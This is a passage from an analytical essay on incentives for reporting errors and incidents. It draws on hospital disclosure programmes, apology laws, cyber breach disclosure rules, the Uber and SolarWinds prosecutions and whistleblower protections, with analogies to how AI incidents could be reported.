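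The Michigan and Illinois hospitals are both academic and self-insured, so the doctor and the hospital have much the same interests when a claim arrives. In community hospitals, the two often have different insurers, each with a reason to blame the other's client. The Illinois team trained ten community hospitals but reported no results from them, partly because the hospitals' risk managers were too busy to collect the data. An AI company that buys a model from one firm and sells it to a clinic is in a similar position to a community hospital, because each of the three organisations could blame the others.

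Five New York hospitals documented what staff told patients after 125 adverse events in general surgery. Staff told the patient or family that something had gone wrong in 79% of cases and expressed sympathy in 64%, but accepted responsibility in only 13%. Some of the events were unpreventable complications, so staff should not have accepted responsibility in every case. But the hospitals attributed the low figure partly to New York law, which did not stop apologies from being used as evidence in court.

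Reports to the New York hospitals' own safety and risk offices were often slow. A quarter of the events reached those offices within a day and half within six days, but a quarter took more than 18 days. AHRQ does not say how much of the delay came from fear rather than busy shifts.

In Texas, the hospitals never managed to set up full programmes, but the university system trained its clinical faculty in disclosure and surveyed them before and after. Positive attitudes to disclosing serious errors rose from 53% to 70%. However, only about 10% of the faculty answered the first survey and 24% the second, so the change may partly reflect who replied. Faculty views did not change on whether admitting an error would lose them the trust of patients and colleagues, which was the question closest to career fear. The Texas project also found nondisclosure terms in 89% of 124 settlement agreements from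 2001 to 2012. Such terms can prevent other hospitals from learning about an error, even when the hospital has been frank with the injured patient.

The best comparison comes from Massachusetts. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (2018), also led by Kachalia, compared four hospitals that adopted such a programme with similar ones that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and no hospital's liability got worse. Most other outcomes did not change significantly. These results are more modest than Michigan's, as one might expect from a study with a comparison group. Healio (2017) describes an earlier evaluation of the Massachusetts programme, in which only 5% of 989 events led to a claim or lawsuit.

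Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) note in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that Medicare's administrators recently began requiring American hospitals to state whether they have a disclosure programme. They add that few organisations run one reliably.

### Apology laws may have backfired

Many American states passed laws that stop a patient's lawyer from using a doctor's apology as evidence. These laws cost much less than a disclosure programme. Legislators hoped doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less.

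McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, studied the effect of apology laws using an insurer's records of malpractice claims from 2004 to 2011. The records covered about 90% of the country's doctors in one undisclosed specialty. By then, 39 states and the District of Columbia had apology laws. For surgeons, the laws did not substantially change the chance of a claim or the average payment. For doctors who did not perform surgery, the laws raised the chance of a lawsuit to almost one and a half times the national average, and average payments also rose.

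McMichael and colleagues attribute the difference to what patients already know. A patient who wakes from an operation with a new injury has reason to suspect a mistake, but one whose doctor missed a diagnosis may have no idea until the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of the trial, but the patient has still heard it and can look for other evidence.

A protected apology can leave a doctor worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of injured patients sue when nobody mentions an error, and half of them win. After an apology, 6% sue, but only 40% of them win because the jury never hears it. The doctor's chance of losing a case rises from 1% to 2.4% per injured patient.

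The study has a serious gap. The researchers could not know how many doctors apologised, so they had to assume that the laws led to more apologies, as Vanderbilt University (2017) pointed out about an earlier version. Ho and Liu had earlier reached a more favourable result, finding that malpractice payments were 13%, or about $32,000, lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But their data left out claims that ended without a payment, so they could not show how the laws affected the total number of claims. The insurer's records included those claims, so McMichael and colleagues' result is stronger evidence on whether patients sue.

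The wording of the laws may also matter. According to JD Supra's *Doctors, Don't Expect a Partial 'Sorry' to Reduce Liability*, only five of the 39 states protect an apology that admits fault. In the others, a doctor can safely say "I'm sorry this happened" but not "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong dose." Patients may reasonably find the safe version insulting. McMichael and colleagues advise doctors to apologise only as part of a full disclosure programme, which also investigates the error and offers compensation.

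### Two ways to protect a report by law

Staff who report to a body outside the hospital also worry that it may be able to pass the report to a court or to their licensing authority. The United States and Denmark dealt with this differently.

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports and analyses of errors that a hospital collects and sends to a patient safety organisation, a body the government lists for this purpose. The patient's lawyers generally cannot obtain these documents or use them in court, with a narrow exception for evidence of a crime. The patient's chart, bills and other original records remain available. This is close to the boundary suggested above for AI incidents, which would protect the engineer's statement and keep the logs open.

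The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing an employee for making such a report in good faith. It does not clearly protect a nurse whose manager claims to be disciplining her for the overdose rather than for reporting it, so a nurse who expects that response gains little from the Act.

Sending reports is voluntary, and there is no national count of what hospital staff reported before 2005, so the Act's effect on reporting is unknown. Its effect on injuries is also unknown.

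Denmark's law, in force since January 2004, protects health professionals who report adverse events. *Effects of the Italian Law on Patient Safety and Health Professional Responsibilities* treats it as Europe's first comprehensive law on patient safety. Reporting is mandatory, and employers, health authorities and courts may not investigate or sanction health professionals because of the report. An American nurse who reports an overdose lacks this protection. The Danish authorities can still act on a reported event if they learn about it another way, such as from a patient's complaint.

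Danish reports grew from several thousand in the first year to well over 100,000 a year a decade later. Much of that growth came from extending the system beyond hospitals, first to general practice and municipal services such as nursing homes, and then to reports from patients and relatives. The duty to report and the immunity also began on the same day, so the growth is no better evidence for removing blame than for compelling people to report. The totals also don't measure whether Danish patients became safer, for the same reason that Edmondson's error counts didn't measure safety.

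### Two prosecutions that frightened doctors and nurses

If removing blame encourages people to report, adding blame should discourage them. Two criminal cases led many doctors and nurses to predict exactly that.

Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee paediatrician at Leicester Royal Infirmary in 2011 when Jack Adcock, a six-year-old in her care, died of sepsis. She had missed signs of how ill he was, on a day when the hospital was short of doctors and a computer failure delayed test results. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence. A tribunal later suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court in January 2018 to strike her off. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August.

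The case alarmed doctors even though it was not about retaliation for a report. British trainees have to write reflections on their own mistakes, and many doctors believed that prosecutors had used hers against her. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said that her training portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. By then, doctors were warning that colleagues would stop writing honest reflections.

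That warning was a prediction and is difficult to test. A doctor who leaves out the one damaging sentence still submits a reflection, so reflections could become less honest without becoming fewer. The case shows how far a belief about punishment can spread, but not how much doctors then left out.

RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, reported her own error. In December 2017, she was caring for Charlene Murphey, who needed a sedative called Versed. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* describes the mistake. Vaught typed "VE" into an automated drug cabinet, which listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. When the cabinet found no match, she used an override, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey died after receiving it.

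Vaught reported the error promptly, as the hospital required, and the hospital fired her eight days later, according to Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. Fortune (2022) reports that the hospital also settled with the family, and that it was an anonymous tip, about a year after the death, that led to the state and federal investigation. A timeline from UT Law CLE shows what followed:

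- In October 2018, the state told Vaught in writing that it would not take action against her licence.
- In July 2021, the nursing board revoked the licence and fined her $3,000.
- In March 2022, a jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.
- In May 2022, the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The authorities acted on someone else's tip, not Vaught's report, so she might have faced the same charges if she had told nobody. But reporting the error did not protect her, and even the state's letter gave her little protection. The FAA's waiver for pilots is more reassuring because it sets out the conditions in advance, whereas officials in Tennessee could change their minds three years later.

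Prosecutors had a reasonable argument that Vaught ignored obvious signs that she had the wrong drug and then failed to monitor the patient. The Hospitalist's *Why nurses are raging and quitting after the RaDonda Vaught verdict* quotes a nurse who thought Vaught deserved prison. Under a just culture, her punishment would depend on whether she had been reckless or merely careless, and people who knew the facts disagreed about that.

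AACN (2022), which represents critical-care nurses, said within days of the verdict that it would make reporting less timely and honest. This was a plausible expert opinion, but nobody had yet measured the effect.

Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one academic hospital in the summer after the verdict. The nurses thought that colleagues would now play down their errors, blame someone else or hesitate to report. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses had kept quiet. Several had also become more cautious in ways that could hurt patients. For example, they refused to act on a doctor's spoken order and waited for a written one while the patient went without the drug. The interviews describe well how the fear works, but eight volunteers cannot show how common it is, and the researchers did not count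 error reports.

The few available counts rose after the verdict. A year later, Becker's Hospital Review asked several hospital groups what had changed, and two of them, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, said that staff were reporting more errors. Hackensack attributed the rise to staff having more time as Covid receded, new software that made reporting easier, and monthly recognition for an employee who had caught a problem early. Cleveland Clinic credited its safety strategy and just culture. Hospitals with falling numbers had little reason to volunteer them to a trade publication, and reports might have risen even faster without the verdict. Still, a general collapse in reporting should have been visible at large hospital groups like these, and it was not. Local conditions may matter more than a trial in another state to a nurse filing a routine report, but the trial may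 weigh more heavily when a patient has died. That difference would not show in total counts, because deaths are a tiny share of reports.

Without waiting for better data, Kentucky's legislature gave health workers immunity from criminal liability for unintentional errors in March 2024, with exceptions for conduct such as wilful harm. The law does not stop hospitals from firing workers for these errors, as happened to Vaught before she was prosecuted.

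### Reporting more and harming fewer

Recent research has done little to settle whether a just culture makes people report incidents. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies, published between 2021 and July 2026, on how organisations treat staff after incidents. Forty measured the distress or recovery of the staff involved, and distress was generally lower where staff had support and a non-punitive culture. Only one study measured disclosure, and none followed staff over time to see whether better treatment led them to report more incidents or near misses. Most were surveys taken at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether good treatment reduces distress or whether less distressed staff simply rate their employer more favourably.

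For now, the evidence that less blame brings more reports rests mainly on Edmondson's eight units and on Illinois, with some support from Michigan and Denmark. None of the four separates the effect of removing blame from everything else that changed or differed at the same time, such as better managers, new procedures or a legal duty. It is reasonable to believe that blame suppresses reports in hospitals, but nobody can reliably estimate how many.

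There is even less evidence on harm to patients. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* (Schultz, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of them on disclosure programmes and apology laws. None measured deaths or injuries among patients. Healio reports frequent safety improvements under the Massachusetts programme. The following year, however, Thomas Gallagher, a leading researcher on disclosure, said the link between such programmes and patient safety was "largely theoretical", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a 2025 study of health staff in Australia and elsewhere, states that hospitals' current ways of reviewing incidents do not effectively reduce preventable harm.

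One reason may be that reporting an error doesn't fix the equipment that allowed it. The medication-safety institute ISMP received reports of errors similar to the one that killed Charlene Murphey, both before and after her death. Fear had not stopped nurses and pharmacists from coming forward in those cases, but the drug cabinets still had to be changed. ISMP recommended that they require five letters of a drug's name in an override search instead of one, so that typing "VE" would not have been enough to find a drug. One manufacturer, Omnicell, added the feature in 2020, but hospitals had to choose to switch it on. Another, BD, made it standard in 2022, more than four years after Murphey died.

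## The case for compulsory disclosure and personal liability

Companies can often choose whether to disclose an incident, and silence usually looks like the better option for them. Disclosing a cyberattack hurts the company but mostly benefits others, such as customers who can change their passwords and companies that can fix the same flaw before attackers reach them. A company would therefore disclose too little even if none of its staff feared for their jobs. Supporters of compulsory disclosure conclude that the law has to make silence worse for the company than disclosure.

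A duty that binds every company also removes much of the disadvantage that candid ones face when their competitors stay silent.

Some supporters would also make executives personally liable, because shareholders pay a company's fines. A chief executive who discloses a serious incident could lose the job soon afterwards, while a fine for hiding it may come years later, when someone else runs the company. A personal penalty would still apply to an executive who had left. Personal liability could also help employees who want to disclose. A security chief who tells the boss that hiding a breach could mean prison has a stronger argument than one who only says it is wrong, and an engineer who files a report because the law requires it looks less like a troublemaker.

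The penalty for silence has to be large, because many hidden incidents stay hidden. Let D be what a company loses when an incident becomes public, q the chance that outsiders discover an incident it hides, and F the penalty for hiding it. Silence then costs q × (D + F) on average, so a company that cares only about money discloses when

**F > D × (1 − q) / q**

As a hypothetical example, suppose D is $20 million. F must exceed $80 million if outsiders would discover one in five hidden incidents, but only $20 million if they would discover half.

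### What American companies must disclose after a cyberattack

Cybersecurity is the best place to test this view because American states have compelled companies to disclose breaches for more than twenty years. California passed the first breach notification law in 2002, and every state now has one. When someone acquires personal information without permission, such as names together with Social Security numbers, the company must usually tell the people affected and, in many states, the attorney general. Some states require only that it do so without unreasonable delay, while California and New York now set a limit of 30 days. Many states excuse a company from giving notice if it investigates and concludes that harm is unlikely, which leaves the decision with the people the notice would embarrass.

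These laws seem to have done a modest amount of good. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared identity theft across states as the laws came in, and estimated in 2011 that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6%. Their study is one of the few on reporting that measured harm to people.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, added a duty to inform investors. Under the rule it adopted in July 2023, a listed company has four business days to disclose a material cyberattack. An attack is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four days start when the company decides the attack is material, not when it discovers the attack. If engineers find a breach on Monday, March 2, and executives judge it material on Monday, March 16, the company has until Friday, March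 20. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in reaching that judgment, but companies can dispute what counts as unreasonable. The US attorney general can also postpone a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the requirement.

The rule would be a poor model for AI incidents because it concerns investors rather than victims. An incident that puts one patient in hospital overnight might matter a great deal to investors in a small startup but not at all to shareholders in one of the largest technology companies. Companies with no publicly traded securities generally don't have to file.

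The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, is meant to warn other potential targets when an organisation suffers a cyberattack. Organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health care will have to report serious attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

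That duty has not begun. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024, and many of the comments it received asked for a narrower scope and less burden. It missed an October 2025 deadline for the final version. In June 2026 it held public meetings to gather more comments (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, so there are still no industry reports required under CIRCIA to study, more than four years after Congress passed it.

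Its design is still worth copying, because it combines a duty to report with a safe harbour. Regulators generally may not punish a company using information they learned only from its report, and nobody can sue the company for submitting the report or use it as evidence in court. A company that fails to report on time may lose this protection, because CISA can demand the information, then subpoena it, and may pass the subpoenaed information to prosecutors and regulators. As with the FAA's waiver for pilots, anyone who finds the underlying facts another way can still use them. These safeguards protect the organisation but not the engineer who found the attack.

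A safe harbour also has to last. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they volunteer information about threats. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* reports that the law expired on October 1, 2025, and that Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until January 30, 2026. A cautious lawyer would hesitate to rely on protection that is due to expire in a few weeks.

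### Share prices and hidden attacks

Judging by share prices, companies have hidden some of their worst cyberattacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack became public, share values fell by about 3.6% for withheld attacks and 0.7% for disclosed ones.

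The difference shouldn't be attributed to getting caught alone. Amir and colleagues think that managers disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones. If so, the withheld attacks would have hurt the share price more even if the company had announced them. Investors may also punish the concealment itself. Outsiders are probably more likely to uncover a big attack than a small one, so the hidden attacks in the sample may be worse than hidden attacks in general.

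If investors heavily penalize concealment, companies already have a reason to disclose and may need less legal pressure. But if withheld attacks led to larger losses simply because they were worse, silence was a sensible gamble. A company that will lose 3.6% of its value whenever the news comes out loses nothing extra by waiting, and may avoid the loss if the news never does, so only a penalty for hiding the attack would give it a reason to disclose.

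Managers also seem to disclose late. The study estimated that they disclose an attack when investors already put the likelihood of one at about 40%. By then the share price reflects part of the damage, so managers have less to protect by keeping quiet. Investors may therefore learn least from voluntary disclosure when they suspect nothing.

The study can't provide a capture rate, because it omits attacks that nobody outside the company discovered. It is good evidence that companies under-report attacks, especially serious ones, but weak evidence of how many go unreported. It also provides little evidence about motive, because the share price would have moved the same way whether a manager withheld news of an attack to protect that price, a bonus or a job.

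Some evidence suggests that a clear legal duty changes how managers behave. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant trading by insiders while their companies were withholding an attack. Managers were less likely to trade in this way where state law clearly required them to report the attack than where it left the decision to them. Because this result concerns trading, it does not prove that clear laws produced more disclosures, but it does count against tests like materiality, which leave the decision to managers.

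### Who loses their job after a breach

Executives have reason to fear for their jobs after a breach, but the risk depends on its cause. *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover* (Banker and Feng, 2019) found that breaches caused by deficient systems were associated with a 72% higher likelihood that the chief information officer, who runs a company's computer systems, would leave. It found no such association for breaches caused by criminal fraud or human error.

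The 72% is a relative increase. If 10% of chief information officers left in an ordinary year, about 17% would leave after a breach of this kind, and most would keep their jobs. Some of those who left may have chosen to, since cleaning up after a breach is unpleasant work. Because the study covers breaches that became known, it can't show whether an executive who hides a breach does better or worse than one who reports it, which is the comparison that matters to an executive deciding whether to disclose.

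If these findings are right, technology chiefs have a motive to distort reports as well as suppress them. A chief who could lose their job over a deficient system, but not over somebody's mistake, would prefer the report to attribute the incident to a mistake. After the credit bureau Equifax lost data on about 147 million people in 2017, its former chief executive told Congress that one individual had failed to pass on an instruction to install a security update. That may have been true, but a company that depends on one person to pass on such an instruction also has a deficient system. In the prescription case, the engineer who approved the update could easily be blamed in the same way.

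Firing the executive may not make the company safer either. Banker and Feng warn that frequent changes in top management carry their own risks and urge firms to take "real, not symbolic" action on security.

### Joseph Sullivan and the breach that Uber hid

Joseph Sullivan had been a federal prosecutor before he became Uber's chief security officer. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Uber's security after a 2014 hack. That hack had exposed the names and driver's licence numbers of 50,000 people, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Sullivan testified to the FTC that November. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say that they had broken into Uber. They had copied data on about 57 million users and drivers.

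Uber paid the two hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements, and Sullivan did not tell the FTC. He treated the payment as a bug bounty, a reward companies offer to researchers who find a flaw and report it responsibly. The agreements falsely stated that the hackers had taken no data. Sullivan told a subordinate that the story outside the security team was to be that the investigation did not exist.

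The breach stayed secret for a year. In 2017 Uber appointed a new chief executive, whose team began asking about the payment, and Sullivan misled them about what the hackers had taken. Uber disclosed the breach that November and fired Sullivan. In 2018 it paid $148 million to settle the states' claims over its failure to notify people.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*). Misprision means knowing about a serious crime, in this case the hackers', and concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

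Sullivan's defence was stronger than the bare facts suggest. He had told Uber's then chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the hack, and a lawyer on Sullivan's team had worked on the nondisclosure agreements. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick, and they gave the lawyer immunity in return for testimony. Bug bounties often come with a promise of secrecy, as Security Boulevard's *Former Uber CISO's Conviction Affirmed by Trial Court* (2023) points out, so a nondisclosure agreement is not in itself a sign of guilt. On appeal, Sullivan's defence lawyer argued that the bounty had authorised what the hackers did, and that nobody had been prosecuted after such an agreement before. Judge Margaret McKeown called this argument "troubling", Courthouse News reports, and observed that the hackers had not qualified for the bounty programme before the hack.

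*USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025) upheld both convictions on appeal in March 2025, and the court refused to rehear the case that November. Sullivan's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) then made a narrower argument to the Supreme Court, that the jury should have had to find a "nexus", or connection, between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. The *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026) replied that the only question was whether the jury instructions had adequately conveyed that requirement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), so the convictions stand.

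### Timothy Brown and the SolarWinds case

The SEC's case against SolarWinds is harder to defend as a way of encouraging disclosure. SolarWinds sells network management software to companies and government agencies. Russian government hackers hid malicious code in its updates, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them before SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. Afterward, the company promoted Timothy Brown, who led its security work, to chief information security officer.

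In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown. It alleged that the company had misled investors about its security before the attack and had understated the attack afterwards. Some of its evidence came from Brown's own warnings, including a 2018 presentation in which he wrote that the "current state of security leaves us in a very vulnerable state". The SEC argued that SolarWinds had described its security much more favorably to the public.

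American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports a fear in the industry that the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and so discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. Documenting a vulnerability creates evidence that the company knew about it, which a security chief can avoid by mentioning it only in conversation. If the engineer in the prescription case had warned in writing that the update needed more testing, her warning would be useful both to her employer and to anyone suing it.

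The SEC reasonably replied that investors had read a public statement about the company's security, and that if Brown knew it was false, his candour inside the company made the public statement worse. Exempting internal warnings would let a company know the truth, publish the opposite and keep the evidence private.

In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had described the attack after discovering it. He found that those claims relied on hindsight and speculation. Fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website survived, including those against Brown (Parker Poe, *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action*, 2025).

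The SEC and the defendants told the court on July 2, 2025 that they had agreed to a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On November 20, the SEC instead dropped the whole case and gave up the right to bring it again. Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* notes that the agency's new enforcement director signed the filing personally, which is unusual, and that the defendants agreed not to seek their legal fees. The agency wrote in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (SEC, 2025) that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion". Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025) suggests that the dismissal may signal a milder approach, but a later commission could change course again. No court decided whether Brown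 had done anything wrong, but he had been a defendant for just over two years, which other security chiefs could reasonably see as a punishment.

### What personal liability changed

It is hard to show that either case led companies to disclose more. The SEC's rule came into force in December 2023, seven weeks after the agency sued Brown and fourteen months after Sullivan's conviction. Any rise in disclosures after that date could be due to the rule, the two cases or an increase in attacks.

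There is clearer evidence of defensive over-reporting. In the rule's first months, several companies used the form for material cyberattacks to disclose attacks they had not judged material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of corporate disclosure at the SEC, asked companies to put such reports under a different heading so that investors could tell which attacks were material. Over-reporting is a much smaller problem than silence, and it gave investors early warnings they might otherwise have missed. It would matter more to an AI regulator with a small staff, because trivial reports could delay its response to a serious one. These companies were also protecting themselves from corporate liability, so their caution is weak evidence of how personal liability would affect disclosure.

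Companies can also file a distorted report on time. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies for playing down how the SolarWinds attack had affected them. One of them, Unisys, had described its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions. It paid $4 million, a small sum for a company with about $2 billion in annual revenue. By the arithmetic above, a penalty of that size would make candour worthwhile only if the company thought it was almost certain to be found out, or if the truth would have harmed it very little.

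Personal liability probably gives lawyers more work, but they already had a role without it. In their interviews, Schwarcz and colleagues heard about lawyers who restricted written findings mainly to protect companies from lawsuits. An executive who fears prosecution has another reason to call a lawyer, and may call a different one because the company's lawyer represents the company. The executive's lawyer may advise saying nothing while the company's lawyer wants a full account. That disagreement would delay a report even if both lawyers gave good advice.

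The evidence on whether liability drives security chiefs out of the job is mostly about attitudes. BlackFog, which sells security software, surveyed 400 technology decision-makers in the United States and Britain in 2024. About 70% said that stories of security chiefs facing personal liability had given them a worse opinion of the role. About a third saw a "no-win" situation in which security leaders faced trouble at work if they reported failings and prosecution if they didn't. But people who dislike a job often stay in it, and BlackFog benefits from alarming answers. Banker and Feng's study measured departures after breaches rather than after prosecutions, so it doesn't answer the question either. Liability may have driven some good people out of the job, but nobody has shown that it did so on a large scale.

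### Punishing the cover-up rather than the breach

Critics object that threatening people who are already afraid will make them hide more. The two prosecutions in medicine worried doctors and nurses for this reason, and Vaught lost her job after reporting her own error promptly. Supporters of liability can reply that a jury convicted Sullivan of concealing the Uber hack from the FTC, which was investigating the company's security, and not for the hack itself. If he had told the FTC in November 2016, he would have faced some embarrassment and perhaps lost his job, but he would not have been convicted.

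The reply is right about incentives, since a penalty for concealment makes silence riskier without making a report any riskier. An executive who understands that Sullivan was convicted for concealing a breach has more reason to disclose than before the conviction. But many executives may not understand this. A security chief who remembers only that a colleague ended up in court after a breach will conclude that disclosure has become riskier. Similarly, after a trial in which the jury never saw the defendant's written reflections, British doctors feared that their own would be used against them.

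The SolarWinds case makes that mistake more understandable. The SEC alleged deception rather than bad security, but its case relied on Brown's frank descriptions of bad security. A law on AI incidents could make the distinction clearer by punishing false statements to the public or a regulator and stating that an internal warning is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. A court could still use the warning to prove that someone lied.

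Liability that depends on knowledge creates another problem, which the reply does not address. Sullivan could be guilty of misprision only because he knew about the hack. Executives can therefore protect themselves either by disclosing the incidents they learn about or by arranging to learn about very few. The second option puts the engineer in a worse position than before, because her report now endangers her boss as well as herself. Some security staff already describe pressure from employers to keep breaches quiet. AI reporting duties that fall only on the company do not close this gap. A law could do so by making executives responsible for what they would have learned from a reasonable reporting system, not just for what they actually learned.

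Even a well-drafted duty to disclose depends on someone discovering breaches. Uber's concealment came to light because the company changed its chief executive, and a longer prison sentence would not have exposed it any earlier. An auditor with access to the payment records might have found it sooner, and the FTC might have too if one of the people who knew about the payment had felt able to report it.

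## The case for protecting and paying whistleblowers

Uber's breach stayed secret for a year because everyone who knew about the payment to the hackers kept quiet. A company that conceals an incident usually owns the logs and employs the witnesses, so outsiders are unlikely to find out unless an insider tells them. Other remedies are little help once a company has decided to conceal an incident. A just culture depends on a promise from the same organisation that now wants silence, and a duty to disclose achieves nothing while executives would rather risk being caught than comply.

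An insider who speaks up takes nearly all the risk. If the engineer in the prescription case told a regulator that her company had hidden the incident, future patients would benefit, but she might lose her job. Advocates for whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing at their own organisation) want the law to protect them from such losses, and sometimes to pay them.

Protecting insiders may also deter concealment, because many people usually have to keep the secret. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) point out in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* that a company can hardly commit fraud without several employees knowing. Suppose ten employees know about an incident and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If better protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the company's risk of exposure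 rises to 40%. The fine needed to make a company disclose an incident that would cost it $20 million then falls from about $89 million to $30 million, by the formula in the previous section. Employees who fear the same boss don't really decide independently, so the true gain could be smaller.

### Bans on retaliation

The United States has many bans on retaliation, each covering certain industries or kinds of report. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles complaints under more than twenty of them. According to LexBlog's *OSHA whistleblower and retaliation protects who what when where and why* (2026), employees have to prove only that they complained in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The bans can therefore protect someone who was mistaken in thinking their employer broke the law.

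Whistleblower laws differ in what employees must prove about the retaliation itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, is fairly generous to employees. Employees of a listed company must show that reporting suspected fraud contributed to their dismissal or demotion. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that employees need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. If this rule covered the engineer and she received a poor rating six months after her report, her company would have to justify the rating, and she would not have to prove that her manager meant to retaliate.

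The workplace safety law of 1970 protects whistleblowers much less than Sarbanes-Oxley does. Under its ban on retaliation, section 11(c), workers have 30 days to complain instead of 180, and only the Labor Department can take the employer to court. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) reports that employers who violate the ban face no fines. It cites a 1990 government report in which fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

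Retaliation can also be petty. OSHA's *Know Your Rights* gives the example of a worker who tells her employer that she has reported a fire hazard. The employer then stops letting her swap shifts, though her colleagues still can.

A whistleblower who wins a case can often get the job back with lost pay. Orr & Reno's *Employers Beware* describes an account manager at a subsidiary of the chemicals company LyondellBasell who was fired after questioning the company's accounting. In 2021, OSHA ordered the company to reinstate the manager and pay $518,189 in lost wages, $145,293 in lost benefits, about $51,000 in interest and $50,000 in compensatory damages, plus legal fees. Most of this money only replaced what the manager had lost. An employer may tolerate that cost if it expects few of the people it fires to complain.

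### Secrecy agreements and anonymous reports

A right to report is little use to someone who has signed a contract that appears to forbid reporting. The SEC therefore prohibits companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from telling it about possible violations. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a form warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the form had stopped from reporting, but employees who keep quiet because of such a warning leave no evidence of it.

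A 2016 federal law also gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Neither rule protects an employee who takes the documents to a newspaper.

Anonymity can prevent retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley requires listed companies to let employees raise accounting concerns anonymously, but Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 companies that have reported a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline since 2008. The SEC also accepts anonymous tips, and people who want an award can remain anonymous if they use a lawyer. But of the 30 whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, only four sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it.

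### How awards work

The False Claims Act, which dates from the American Civil War, lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep a share of the money recovered, generally 15 to 30%. The SEC's programme, which Congress created in 2010, does not require the whistleblower to sue. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency pays 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects in a case where they exceed $1 million, provided that the whistleblower volunteered original information that led to the case. If the SEC collected a $5 million fine, the award would be between $500,000 and $1.5 million.

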